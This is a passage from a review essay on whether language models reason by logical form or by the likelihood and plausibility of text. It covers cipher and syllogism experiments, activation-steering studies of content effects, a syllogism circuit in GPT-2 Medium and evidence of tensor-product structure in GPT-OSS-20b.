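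## Tests of whether likelihood sways answers to logical questions

To test whether likelihood affects a model's answers, experimenters can use questions with a single correct answer. They keep the task the same, vary how likely the correct answer is as a piece of text, and count the errors. A system that only applied the rules of the task would make as many errors when the correct answer was likely as when it was unlikely.

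### Likely and unlikely answers

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) ran the best-known tests of this kind, on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They reasoned that training a model to predict the next word would still affect it when people use it for other tasks, so they expected the models to do better on likely answers than on unlikely ones, and better on common tasks than on rare ones.

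In one task the models decoded a cipher that shifts every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. GPT-4 got 51% right when the answer was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely sequence of words. When it had to reverse a list of words, it got 97% right if the result was a likely sentence and 53% if it wasn't, even though the steps are the same either way.

GPT-4's accuracy also depended on how common the task was. A cipher that shifts each letter by 13 places appears over 100 times more often in Internet text than one that shifts by 12. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" from the common cipher, but from the rare one it produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." It could also multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but when told to multiply by 7/5 and add 31, it answered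 457.6 instead of 490.2.

The sentence about the apocalypse has the right number of words, and its fourth word is correct. The rest is fluent English that the cipher doesn't support, as one would expect from a model that falls back on likelihood when it can't finish a calculation. But the 13% is evidence against the claim that likelihood alone determines the output. A system that used only the likelihood of sentences would almost never produce one particular unlikely sequence of words, so GPT-4 must have used the cipher to get those answers.

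McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated part of the study with a preview version of o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. On ciphers, o1's accuracy ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. It was also much better than earlier models at rare versions of tasks, though some of the gap between common and rare versions returned on harder problems. For example, when every word in a list began with the letter i, o1 sorted the list into alphabetical order more accurately than into reverse alphabetical order.

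o1 also tended to write more tokens of reasoning when the answer was unlikely. The same happened with some rare tasks that it had no trouble getting right. It formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 100% accuracy and from the second letters with 99.9%, but it used far more tokens for the second letters. McCoy and colleagues suggest that likely text may have an advantage while the model writes its chain of thought, or when it settles on one line of reasoning among several. They couldn't tell which, because OpenAI hid the chains.

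These models date from 2023 and 2024, and nobody seems to have published a rerun on a 2026 model. A rerun would need to count tokens as well as errors, since a current model might solve every cipher but still use more tokens on the unlikely sentences.

### Familiar conclusions

A verdict on an argument can be a single word, which leaves little room to vary how likely its wording is. Experimenters can instead vary how familiar the argument's conclusion is. McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, did this for textual entailment with Meta's LLaMA-65B, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM-540B. They first asked each model about the conclusion alone. If the model labeled it true, they called the conclusion attested, because the training text had probably stated it in some form.

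They then replaced the verb phrase in each original premise with a randomly chosen one. "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" supports the conclusion that he is a politician from Texas, but "George Bush resided in Texas" doesn't. "Entails" was now nearly always the wrong answer, yet the three models were 1.9, 2.2 and 2.0 times as likely to give it when the conclusion was attested. A manual check found that 9.6% of the new premises entailed their conclusions, so a few of the answers counted as errors were correct. LLaMA and PaLM had received no post-training, which suggests that the bias comes from base training. Instructing the models to ignore memorized information made little difference.

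In another experiment, McKenna and colleagues replaced the names in entailments without changing whether they held. For example, "India exports tons of rice" entails "India exports rice", just as "Sloterdijk exports tons of oatmeal cookies" entails "Sloterdijk exports oatmeal cookies". GPT-3.5 recognised 92.3% of the entailments with the original names, 66.5% with rare names and 55.3% with common ones. Many of its correct answers therefore seem to have depended on recognising a fact, but it still recognised more than half of the entailments without one.

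Some of the remaining effect may have come from another shortcut, judging entailment by how rare the wording is. Specific words are usually rarer than general ones, and specific claims tend to entail general ones, as "sprint" entails "run". When McKenna and colleagues hid the names and used random premises, the models were 1.6 to 2.0 times as likely to wrongly answer "entails" if the premise's wording was rarer than the conclusion's.

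A model can have these biases and still score well on average. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect, GPT-3.5 scored 85.0 on the original problems where relying on attestation would give the right answer, and 10.8 on those where it would give the wrong one.

People make similar mistakes. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022) cites an experiment by Evans and colleagues in which people accepted invalid arguments 90% of the time when the conclusion was believable. Psychologists call this belief bias. For example, many people accept that if all students read, and some readers write essays, then some students write essays. Far fewer accept the equally invalid argument that if all students read, and some readers are professors, then some students are professors.

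Lampinen and colleagues gave new problems of this kind to people and to models of the time, such as GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2. Both were more accurate when the conclusion's plausibility agreed with the argument's validity. This influence of plausibility on judgments of validity is called a content effect. Most of the effect came from accepting plausible conclusions. When the conclusion was implausible, the judgments of people and most of the models depended more on whether it followed. People and models also tended to fail on the same individual problems. Bertolazzi and colleagues have since measured the content effect in newer models.

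Lampinen and colleagues also used a puzzle in which four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. Testing the rule requires turning over the D and the 7, but most people choose the D and the 3. In an earlier study they cite, even mathematicians solved fewer than half of such puzzles. People do much better when the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21, and realistic rules also helped several of the models.

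People show content effects too, yet they can infer, so a content effect doesn't prove that a system doesn't infer. But this similarity doesn't show that models reason as people do, because a model that learned from human writing could reproduce human mistakes by a different process.

### Likelihood and logical form

Wang and Shi (2025), in *Logical forms complement probability in understanding language model (and human) performance*, measured likelihood itself, rather than whether a conclusion's content is attested or plausible, and compared its influence with that of logical form. They wrote 24,000 questions about everyday events whose outcomes were neither plausible nor implausible. For example, if either Jane is watching a show or John is reading a book, and Jane isn't watching a show, does it follow that John is reading a book? The questions covered 24 logical forms, half of them fallacies,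 and some used "may" or "must".

For each question they calculated the perplexity, a measure of how unexpected the text is to the model, averaged over its tokens. Across ten open-weight models, answers to valid arguments were less accurate when the question had higher perplexity, but the correlation between perplexity and accuracy was only −0.09. The type of argument and the presence of "may" or "must" also predicted accuracy. In a second version of the questions, which used invented words, as in "Neva is balaring a montery", perplexity rose from about 10 to about 30, but accuracy often changed little and the differences between argument types mostly remained.

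This makes it doubtful that a question's likelihood explains most errors. It is weaker evidence that the models follow logical form, because form can affect accuracy without changing how a model reasons. The correct answer to every valid argument is "yes", so a model that tends to say "no" when it sees "must" will score lower on arguments with "must". Wang and Shi found this tendency.

Their results for fallacies help to separate the two. On "either-or" arguments, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B gave "yes" 61% of the probability it divided between "yes" and "no" when the conclusion followed, but only 12% when it didn't. It was evidently responding to something that goes with validity. The French company Mistral's Mixtral 8x7B did as well on these arguments but failed completely on the following pair:

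- If Jane isn't watching a show, John is reading a book. John isn't reading. So Jane is watching a show.
- If Jane isn't watching a show, John is reading a book. Jane is watching. So John isn't reading.

The first argument is valid and the second is a fallacy. Mixtral gave "yes" a probability of 2% on arguments like the first and 19% on arguments like the second, when the valid arguments should have had the higher probability. Wang and Shi also tested o1 on a sample of 2,000 questions. It got 78% of the first kind right, all of the second kind, and 93% overall. The people they tested got 60% right overall.

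Premises can also directly affect likelihood. In *Word Surprisal Correlates with Sentential Contradiction in LLMs*, Shi, Hauer and colleagues (2026) measured surprisal, the negative logarithm of a word's probability, which is higher for less expected words. "Valletta" has a surprisal of 0.16 in "The capital of Malta is Valletta". After the false premise that the capital is Brasília, this rises to 2.5. When "since" and "therefore" join the two sentences, it rises to 12.8. So a premise can make a true statement unlikely, which wouldn't happen if likelihood depended only on how familiar a fact is.

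Shi and colleagues tested four small models, with three to four billion parameters, and counted a statement as contradicting its premise if its average surprisal was above a cutoff. This method was right 83% to 100% of the time on facts about capitals, languages and software, where every statement that contradicted its premise was also false in the real world. It was right only 62% to 64% of the time on sentence pairs that people had written, where chance is 50%. Accuracy also fell when the premise about a capital was false and the second sentence was true, though it fell less when the wording included "since" and "therefore".

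Negation caused particular trouble. After the premise "John is not in the kitchen", one of the Llama models still gave "kitchen" the third-lowest surprisal of the candidate words in "John is in the kitchen". Shi and colleagues attribute such results to a preference for words that are common in training or have just appeared. The same model also gave "kitchen" too high a probability after the premise that John was in the bedroom, yet when they asked it directly whether being in the bedroom contradicted being in the kitchen, it correctly answered that it did. The likelihood a model assigns to a conclusion can therefore be a poor guide to how it answers a direct question about that conclusion.

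### Shortcuts where nothing is familiar

Models also make systematic errors about things that don't exist, where plausibility can't be the cause. Richardson, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning*, gave 38 models 383 problems on subjects such as imaginary alchemy. Suppose that either cosmic dust transmutes and vital mercury bends time, or cosmic dust grants immortality and vital mercury affects spirits. Suppose also that cosmic dust grants immortality. It doesn't follow that vital mercury affects spirits, although that conclusion is tempting, because the first alternative could still be the true one.

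Richardson and colleagues chose only problems where a theory of human reasoning predicts a fallacy. According to the theory, people treat an "or" as a question and the next premise as its answer, so they drop the other alternative too early. On average, models gave logically correct answers 41% of the time, and models with higher user ratings did no better than the rest. But a larger share of the higher-rated models' errors were the ones the theory predicts for people, though the correlation between rating and this share was a modest 0.36.

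Reversing the order of the premises, which does not affect what they entail, turned many of the fallacies into correct answers, including 68% of GPT-4.5's, 50% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 20% of Gemma 3 27B's. Some of these answers would probably have changed on a second attempt anyway, but the effect was significant for most models. Likelihood may play a part, since human writing contains these fallacies, which could make them likely continuations. Richardson and colleagues mention this possibility but claim no mechanism. The newest models they tested date from early 2025, and they limited reasoning models to 2,400 tokens of thought.

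A problem can also contain clues to its answer that have nothing to do with the reasoning. *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (2022) calls these clues statistical features and examines them in randomly generated logic problems. In one collection, the conclusion followed in well over half of the problems with more than 40 rules. Extra premises never cancel an entailment, so a conclusion is more likely to follow when there are more rules, unless the collection is deliberately built to prevent this. A model in training could do fairly well by counting rules and guessing "yes" for long problems. Balancing the collection can remove this clue, at least for problems with up to 80 rules, but others may remain.

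Making the problems easy doesn't solve this. In *There's No Such Thing as Simple Reasoning for LLMs*, Ariyani, Bouraoui and colleagues trained small models on 100,000 problems that take at most three steps. In one example, Alice is sincere or not judgmental, she is judgmental or timid, and she is not timid, so she is sincere. The models were almost perfect on new problems from the same generator. Llama 3.2 3B got 97% of the three-step ones right, but it got 69% on three-step problems from a different generator, which repeated some premises and put the plain facts last.

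Changing only the position of the plain facts lowered the accuracy of the larger Llama 3.1 8B by up to 14%. Adding repeated or rearranged premises to its training reduced these problems but didn't remove them. Even without special training for the task, the reasoning model o3-mini got at least 98% right on every set. These shortcuts therefore seem to be a weakness of models that answer immediately, at least when the problem is this short.

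In *RELIC*, Petty, Hu and colleagues (2026) report that reasoning models also went back to shortcuts on longer problems. They gave models a grammar, which is a list of rules for replacing symbols, and asked whether the rules could produce a given string. For example, one rule might replace S with A and B, and others might replace A and B with further symbols until only a string like "t43 t51" is left. The task is similar to asking whether a conclusion can be derived. The symbols were meaningless and the grammars were new, so knowledge of the world and memory of the problem could not help.

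In April and May 2025, Petty and colleagues tested eight models on 200 grammars, some with nearly 500 rules for combining symbols, and strings of up to 50 symbols. OpenAI's o3 did best, with 70% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. All eight models dropped to about chance on the largest grammars.

To find out what the models were doing, Petty and colleagues had GPT-5 classify the chains of thought of the three GPT-4.1 models. On very short strings, these models often tried to derive the string from the rules. On longer strings, they switched to arguments from features such as the string's length. One model correctly rejected a string, but its reason was that the string lacked a symbol that wasn't in the grammar. The standard method takes about eight times as much work when the string is twice as long, yet the models' chains stopped growing at around a tenth of the permitted length and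 then got shorter. The chains of o3 and o4-mini are hidden, but their lengths followed the same pattern, so Petty and colleagues believe these two models also switched to guessing.

The models guessed differently. GPT-4.1 answered "no" for most strings of every length, while GPT-4.1 nano answered "yes" for nearly all the longest ones. So a model that stops applying the rules doesn't necessarily give the answer that is more probable in any useful sense, and may instead follow its own bias toward "yes" or "no".

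### Supplied rules against learned ones

The grammars had no ordinary meaning that could compete with the rules, but *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (2025) creates that conflict deliberately. It tests whether models can work out what a computer program does when the prompt redefines the programming language. *Exploring the question "Can large language models (LLMs) condition their reasoning..."*, a November 2026 summary from CosmicAI, the research institute involved, describes two kinds of change. One swaps the meanings of familiar symbols, so that "+" subtracts and "−" adds. The other assigns operations such as addition and subtraction to characters from the rare Caucasian Albanian script.

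Eleven models that were at the frontier when the work began had to predict a program's final state, the rule that applied at a given point, or the whole course of its execution. Many did well under the normal rules, but accuracy dropped sharply under the new ones. CosmicAI reports that only Gemini 2.5 Pro was reliable on all three tasks, and that even it failed on programs with nested loops and other complex structures.

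A follow-up, *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (2026), asked open-weight coding models whether a program would run or stop with an error, and which of the supplied rules the program broke if it stopped. The models did best on short, human-written programs under normal rules. Their performance fell sharply when the rules were changed or the programs were longer. The results don't cover the strongest models of late 2026.

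The two kinds of change separate two causes of failure. A model that fails on the Albanian characters is having trouble with unfamiliar rules, because it has hardly any experience of the characters and so can't be relying on their usual meaning. If it does worse still when "+" and "−" are swapped, the extra errors suggest that the symbols' usual meanings are interfering. The specific wrong answer is even more informative. Under swapped rules, 7 + 2 is 5, so a model that answers 9 has applied the rule it learned in training, while one that answers 4 has made some other error.

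### A bias or a missing inference

A model whose errors depend on likelihood may still be making inferences. Someone decoding a cipher from a smudged page might find that the letters favour the correct sentence over a rival by 20 to 1. If the correct sentence was also 10 times as likely as the rival before anyone looked at the page, the combined odds are 200 to 1 in its favour. If the rival was 100 times as likely, the odds are 5 to 1 for the rival, and the decoder chooses the wrong sentence despite using the cipher in both cases. Favouring likely sentences helps with most ordinary messages and hurts with strange ones. GPT-4's drop from 51% to 13% could therefore come from real but unreliable decoding combined with a sensible preference for likely sentences.

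The same can happen with validity. The table compares three imaginary systems by how often each says "valid". The first uses only plausibility. The second always responds to both validity and plausibility. Validity raises or lowers a score by 2, plausibility raises or lowers it by 1, and the chance of saying "valid" is 1/(1 + e^−score). The third reasons perfectly on 73% of problems and relies on plausibility for the rest.

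| Argument | Plausibility only | Inference with a constant bias | Inference with a fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, plausible conclusion | 100% | 95% | 100% |
| Valid, implausible conclusion | 0% | 73% | 73% |
| Invalid, plausible conclusion | 100% | 27% | 27% |
| Invalid, implausible conclusion | 0% | 5% | 0% |

The first system is easy to rule out because its verdicts never change with validity. The other two have a content effect and are equally accurate when plausibility and validity conflict, so they are hard to distinguish by overall error rate.

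Easy problems can help show whether a model has a constant bias toward plausible conclusions or falls back on plausibility only when it can't work out the answer. If it is only a fallback, plausibility should have no effect on problems the model can solve. A constant bias would still shift the probability the model gives to "valid", even when the shift is too small to change the verdict. In the easiest task used by Lampinen and colleagues, participants had to complete sentences like "If puddles are bigger than seas, then". Plausibility had no significant effect on accuracy, but it did affect the models' confidence, which suggests a constant bias, at least in those older models.

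A better experiment would use pairs of arguments, one valid and one invalid, with the same conclusion and nearly the same premises. Changing a premise can also change how likely the conclusion is, so the experimenters would measure its likelihood after each set of premises and keep only the pairs in which it is at least as likely in the invalid argument as in the valid one. If a model still says "valid" more often for the valid arguments, the likelihood of the conclusion can't be the reason. Varying the order and number of premises would guard against shortcuts like those that Ariyani and colleagues found. Recording the probability of each verdict at several levels of difficulty would distinguish a constant bias from a fallback on harder problems.

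Existing studies each use part of this design. Lampinen and colleagues varied plausibility and validity separately, but they based plausibility on what people believe instead of measuring the conclusion's likelihood given the premises. Wang and Shi measured the likelihood of whole questions, and Shi and colleagues measured the likelihood of individual statements, but neither study compared likelihood with the models' verdicts across valid and invalid arguments.

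## What has been found inside models: validity, plausibility and symbolic structure

Researchers often can't tell from a model's wrong verdicts whether it lacks a procedure for judging validity or has one that something else overrides. The numbers the model computes while producing an answer can help distinguish these cases, and researchers can read and change those numbers in open-weight models, whose parameters are public.

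### Activations, directions and steering

A language model processes text in a series of layers, often several dozen. For each token it has a list of activations, usually a few thousand numbers long, and each layer updates the list by adding to those numbers. Components called attention heads bring in information from the lists of earlier tokens, so the list for an argument's last token can reflect the premises.

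A list of numbers marks a point in space, and the difference between two points gives a direction. Suppose a list has only two numbers, which average (3, 2) when a model is about to answer "valid" and (1, 1) when it is about to answer "invalid". The direction from "invalid" to "valid" is then (2, 1). Steering means adding such a direction to the activations while the model is running to see whether its answer changes.

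Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions align. It is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. For (2, 1) and (1, 2), it is (2 × 1 + 1 × 2) ÷ (√5 × √5) = 0.8. In a space of 5,000 dimensions, two random directions nearly always have a cosine between −0.05 and 0.05.

### How far plausibility sways ten models

Bertolazzi and colleagues tested ten models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3 families and Google's Gemma 3. They filled each of the 64 types of premise pair with ten sets of related terms, such as labradors, dogs and canines. Each combination appeared once with a true conclusion and once with a false one, for a total of 1,280 syllogisms, about 42% of them valid.

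Their measure of the content effect compares accuracy on arguments where plausibility points to the right verdict with accuracy where it points to the wrong one:

content effect = ½ × [(accuracy on valid arguments with plausible conclusions − accuracy on valid arguments with implausible ones) + (accuracy on invalid arguments with implausible conclusions − accuracy on invalid arguments with plausible ones)]

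The result is 0 if plausibility makes no difference and 1 if it decides every verdict. These are the accuracies of two of the models when they had to answer immediately:

| Model | Valid, plausible | Valid, implausible | Invalid, implausible | Invalid, plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 100.00% | 60.92% | 98.04% | 67.50% |
| Qwen3-14B | 97.33% | 60.92% | 97.06% | 90.83% |

For Qwen2.5-32B, the two differences are 39.08 and 30.54 percentage points, which average 34.81, so the content effect is 0.348. For Qwen3-14B, the differences are 36.41 and 6.23, which give a content effect of 0.213. Most of Qwen3-14B's bias therefore consisted of rejecting valid arguments with absurd conclusions. Neither model relied on plausibility alone, since that would have given 0% in the second and fourth columns.

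When the ten models answered immediately, their content effects ranged from 0.063 to 0.418. With a chain of thought, no model's effect exceeded 0.147. The effect fell to 0.096 for Qwen2.5-32B and to 0.014 for Qwen3-14B (0.017 in a second table in the paper). It hardly changed for Qwen3-32B, which started at only 0.063.

### Two directions that overlap

To find a validity direction, Bertolazzi and colleagues recorded the model's activations at the last token before its verdict. They took the average activation for arguments the model called valid and subtracted the average for those it called invalid. They grouped the arguments by the model's own verdicts, right or wrong, to learn what the model treats as valid. They found the plausibility direction the same way, using single statements, such as "All evergreens are pines", that the model called true or false.

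They then steered the model toward the opposite of each verdict, adding the validity direction if it had said "invalid" and subtracting it if it had said "valid". In the early layers this changed almost no verdicts, but in some late layers it reversed nearly all of them. Steering with the plausibility direction had the same effect on judgments of truth.

In the layers where steering worked well, the validity and plausibility directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.53 to 0.64 in Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-14B, though the paper gives the lower end as 0.48 in one passage. As controls, Bertolazzi and colleagues extracted directions for whether a request is harmless and for whether one term is more general than another. The validity direction had a cosine similarity of 0.10 to 0.13 with one control and −0.12 to −0.17 with the other.

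If the cosine is 0.6, a step along the plausibility direction is also a step 0.6 times as long towards "valid". Steering along one direction should therefore affect the other judgment, and it did. In nearly every model, steering along the plausibility direction in at least one layer reversed more than three quarters of the validity verdicts. The exception was Qwen3-4B, where about half changed. Steering along the validity direction could also reverse judgments of truth.

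This is good evidence that the overlap can affect verdicts, but weaker evidence about how the models reason. As with activation patching, changing the answer late in the network doesn't show that the direction helps to compute it. Also, answering "valid" or "true" endorses what the prompt says, so the two directions may overlap partly because both reflect a general tendency to endorse. The harmlessness control counts somewhat against this, since "harmless" is a favourable answer too. A more direct test would ask whether an argument is faulty, so that "yes" would mean "invalid".

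Bertolazzi and colleagues also compared the overlap with the content effect across 57 combinations of model and prompt. Each 0.1 increase in cosine was associated with a content effect about 0.056 higher (95% confidence interval 0.010 to 0.101), a statistically significant but imprecise estimate. Answering immediately instead of after a chain of thought was associated with a content effect 0.188 higher.

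A chain of thought greatly reduced the content effect but did not significantly change the overlap. One explanation is that plausibility still shifts the model's activations but seldom determines the verdict. In plots of Qwen2.5-32B's activations, many arguments lay close to the boundary between "valid" and "invalid" when the model answered immediately, so such a shift could change the verdict. After a chain of thought, the two groups were further apart, and the same shift may not have been enough to change it.

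### Attempts to remove the bias

Bertolazzi and colleagues also tried to remove plausibility's influence. This tests whether plausibility only interferes with a sound procedure for judging validity. They took a model's average activations over all the validity questions and subtracted its average over all the questions about truth. They then multiplied the difference by 1.5 and added it to the model's activations while it judged arguments.

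In Qwen2.5-32B, this cut the content effect from 0.348 to 0.072, but accuracy rose only from 81.62% to 82.21%, so the errors became more evenly spread but not much rarer. Either the model had no reliable underlying procedure, at least when answering immediately, or the correction damaged that procedure. In Qwen3-14B, the content effect fell from 0.213 to 0.043 and accuracy rose from 86.54% to 96.70%, which fits the interference explanation much better. However, the paper gives the same 96.70% accuracy for Qwen3-14B with a chain of thought, so the figure may be a copying error.

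Bertolazzi and colleagues chose the layer for each correction by looking at the results, which probably makes the improvement look larger than it would be on new arguments. Each correction is the same for every argument, so it can't cancel the plausibility of a particular conclusion. It must work by changing how later layers respond to the activations or by shifting the boundary between the two verdicts.

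In *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, Valentino, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested eight models with 1 to 9 billion parameters on about 16,000 syllogisms. They shifted the models' activations away from those behind biased errors and towards those behind correct verdicts. On questions without worked examples, this raised the accuracy of Llama 3.2 1B from 58% to 74%, but no strength of steering improved Llama 3.2 3B or Qwen 2.5 3B.

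They then made the steering depend on the argument. A separate program compared the model's activations with stored ones from arguments labelled valid or invalid, and steered according to the majority label among the closest matches. This helped some models that had not responded before, and accuracy rose by as much as 15 percentage points. The gain suggests that the activations contained information about validity that the model hadn't fully used in its answer. It isn't evidence that the model's own procedure had recovered, because the program was classifying the arguments as valid or invalid itself.

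Detecting validity in a model's activations doesn't guarantee that editing them will control its verdict. Cho and Kweon (2026), in *Reproducing and Stress-Testing Two Approaches to LLM Reasoning Reliability*, tested related editing methods, though not Bertolazzi and colleagues' correction. In two models, a simple classifier could tell valid conclusions from fallacious ones with 82% accuracy at the best point in the network. But steering along the direction it used had about the same effect as steering along a random one. A second model accepted only 28% of a sample of the conclusions labeled valid, so the labels were poor and the classifier may have picked up differences in style.

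Cho and Kweon had one success, on a small set of syllogisms. Removing a direction for believability raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 97.5% to 100%, a difference of only one argument out of the 40 tested.

### A circuit for one form of syllogism

The directions describe a model's state near the verdict. To find the steps that lead to a conclusion, Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, studied GPT-2 Medium, an old base model with 345 million parameters. They gave it "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are" and compared the scores it gave to C, the correct completion, and B. To locate the components that connect the premises, they changed the second B to a different letter, then restored activations from the original run one part at a time. They describe four stages:

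1. Some attention heads favour B, because "A are" was followed by B in the first premise.
2. Other heads detect that B occurs in both premises.
3. A head in a middle layer lowers the score of the repeated B.
4. Later heads carry C to the end of the text, where it overtakes B.

Disabling these heads made the model worse at the task. When Kim and colleagues instead disabled all the other heads, performance recovered completely. The circuit was therefore both necessary and sufficient for arguments made of letters, and this remained true when the researchers replaced the letters with numbers or "all" with "each".

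With ordinary words, the circuit was still necessary, but it was sufficient only when the premises were true, not when they were false, as in "All pilots are people. All people are blond." Kim and colleagues suspected that other heads were bringing in world knowledge, so they changed the subject of the argument, which shouldn't affect the choice between the other two terms. The model's preference for the right answer barely changed with letters, but with words it dropped by an average of about three times the baseline preference.

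The circuit responds to the match between the two Bs, which allows the premises to be chained, so it does more than repeat a premise. But it is far from a general procedure for syllogisms. GPT-2 Medium exceeded 60% accuracy on only four of 15 valid forms, and the circuit was necessary and sufficient for all four. On "All C are B. No A are B. Therefore, no A are", the model produced the correct answer, C, only 4% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from choosing at random between B and C. Because all 15 forms are valid, the results don't show whether the circuit would also produce a fallacy when B occurs twice in an invalid argument.

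Chan and colleagues' objection to drawing conclusions about reasoning from base models also applies here. Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern in Llama 3.2 1B and two of the four Pythia models they tested, and a variant of it in two small Qwen models. Among the GPT-2 models, the largest of which had 1.5 billion parameters, the heads' contributions became more complex as size increased.

### Words bound to positions

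Any procedure for syllogisms must track which term is in which position. "All dogs are cats" and "All cats are dogs" contain the same words, so a model that only added together the lists of numbers representing each word would get the same result for both.

The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed tensor product representations in 1990 as a way for a neural network to keep such sentences apart. Each word is a filler and each position is a role, and both have their own lists of numbers. To bind a filler to a role, one multiplies every number in the first list by every number in the second. Suppose dogs are (1, 2), cats are (3, 1), the subject role is (1, 1) and the predicate role is (1, −1). For "All dogs are cats", leaving out "all" and "are":

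| | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| Dogs as subject | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |
| Cats as predicate | 3, −3 | 1, −1 |
| Sum | 4, −2 | 3, 1 |

The rows of the sum for "All cats are dogs" are 4, 2 and 3, −1, so the two sentences now differ. No single number in the sum stands for dogs or for the subject, but the structure can still be recovered. Adding the two numbers in each row and halving gives (3, 1), so the subject is cats. Subtracting the second number from the first and halving gives (1, 2), so the predicate is dogs.

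McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, ask whether ordinary networks develop this kind of structure without anyone designing it. Smolensky is one of the authors. They allow for a network that stretches, rotates or shifts the numbers, so their formula for a text's activations is

E = W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b,

where each f is a filler, each r is its role, ⊗ is the multiplication in the table, W mixes the resulting numbers and b shifts them.

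Their method, DISCOVER, starts with a guess about the roles. A program then adjusts the fillers, the roles, W and b until the formula's output is as close as possible to the network's real activations. The researchers then replace the real activations with that output and check whether the network still answers correctly. The formula is too simple to fit every network regardless of which roles are guessed. For networks trained to reverse lists of letters, using positions counted from both ends as the roles gave at least 99.98% accuracy, but using positions counted only from the left did poorly.

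### Replacing a model's record of the premises

The main test used GPT-OSS-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on six tasks, including arithmetic, simple programs and syllogisms. One syllogism had the premises "No polite agents are painters" and "All gamblers are painters", and the model had to pick the first valid conclusion from a list of four. The correct answer was that no gamblers are polite agents. The model had to answer immediately and got 76% of the syllogisms right, its lowest score on the six tasks.

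The roles for syllogisms included "the adjective modifying the predicate noun in the second premise". McCoy and colleagues assumed that the activations for each token also record all the tokens before it. They replaced the activations for the whole problem in every layer and kept the original ones only for the parts of the prompt that never changed. On every task, the model's average accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of its original score. Giving every word the same role, which discards word order, worked less well.

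Those results could still arise if the formula had stored a separate code for every pairing of a word and a position. To test this, McCoy and colleagues fitted it on data that left out certain nouns in certain positions. On syllogisms with two such unseen pairings, the model still got 94% right in a tuning run, whereas guessing which noun went where would give 50%. The formula could handle the unseen pairings only because the model's activations combine words and positions systematically. This worked well on all of the six tasks except arithmetic.

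Changing part of the structure also changed the answers. In one experiment, the model had to put "The economists stopped the polite tourists" into the present tense. McCoy and colleagues edited the model's activations, subtracting "polite" as a description of the object and adding it as a description of the subject. The model then answered as if the economists had been polite. Such edits to adjectives worked 98% of the time, and 31 kinds of edit across the six tasks worked 90.3% of the time on average. That average combines syllogisms with easier tasks, so the success rate on syllogisms alone could be quite different.

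The edits are strong evidence that the model uses this structure. But the formula may not match it exactly, because a formula with more detailed roles than the network needs can still reproduce the network's behaviour. McCoy and colleagues also think the symbols in real networks are imprecise. In another experiment, they trained a decoder to reconstruct complex sentences from GPT-OSS's activations at the final full stop. It reconstructed 71% of the sentences exactly from the real activations and 96% from the formula's approximation of them, which suggests that the formula had removed noise from the structure.

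The results are much weaker evidence about inference. The formula adds up separate contributions from words in positions, but whether a conclusion follows depends on how the premises combine. The model therefore probably did most of the work of combining them after the replacement, as it wrote its answer. McCoy and colleagues leave the questions of how the model produces and uses the structure to future work. On the mechanism standard, they have good evidence of states that represent the premises, but not yet of a rule that acts on those states.

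### How a model can have the structure and still be biased

Plausibility can affect a model's verdict even when the model has recorded the premises accurately. One example is the argument that all canines are cats and all canines are dogs, so some dogs are cats. A model could record every term in its proper position and use that record to compute that the conclusion follows, while also encoding the fact that no dogs are cats. If both feed into the verdict, the second can outweigh the first.

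Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model answers "valid" when its total along the validity direction is above 0. Its logical reasoning contributes 1.5. The false conclusion contributes −3 along the plausibility direction, which adds −1.8 along the validity direction because the cosine between the two directions is 0.6. The total is −0.3, so the model wrongly answers "invalid". If a chain of thought raises the logical contribution to 5, the total becomes 3.2 and the model correctly answers "valid", although the directions overlap as much as before.

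This account fits both sets of results, but nobody has yet tested it on a single model. The syllogisms in McCoy and colleagues' experiment were about painters, gamblers and other occupations, so no conclusion was much more plausible than another. One could test the account by applying their edits to the arguments about dogs and cats. One edit would move the terms to make the argument invalid while keeping its conclusion. Another would replace a term throughout to make the conclusion plausible while keeping the argument's form. If the model applied only a rule of logic, only the first edit would change its verdict.

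### From small open models to the strongest ones

The models in these studies have at most 32 billion parameters, and outside researchers can't read the activations of the leading closed models. The evidence for symbolic structure seems more likely to carry over to those closed models, because McCoy and colleagues found such structure in small networks of several designs and in seven language models, from GPT-2 XL to Gemma 3 27B. The circuit in GPT-2 Medium is a much less certain guide, since it fails on most forms of syllogism and already varies among small models.

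Content effects appear to shrink in stronger models. Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, tested 14 models on 160 syllogisms. The most biased model was 46.9 percentage points more accurate when plausibility agreed with validity than when it conflicted, but the difference was below 2 points for the best performers. The comparison is rough because half of the syllogisms used nonsense words, and Poddar and colleagues counted the conclusions of those syllogisms as unbelievable.

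A model can show a small content effect even if its validity and plausibility directions haven't separated. In the models Bertolazzi and colleagues studied, a chain of thought reduced the effect without separating the directions. The developers of closed models could check for separation in stronger models by measuring the overlap between the directions and by steering along the plausibility direction on progressively harder arguments.

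## Whether written chains of thought carry the inference

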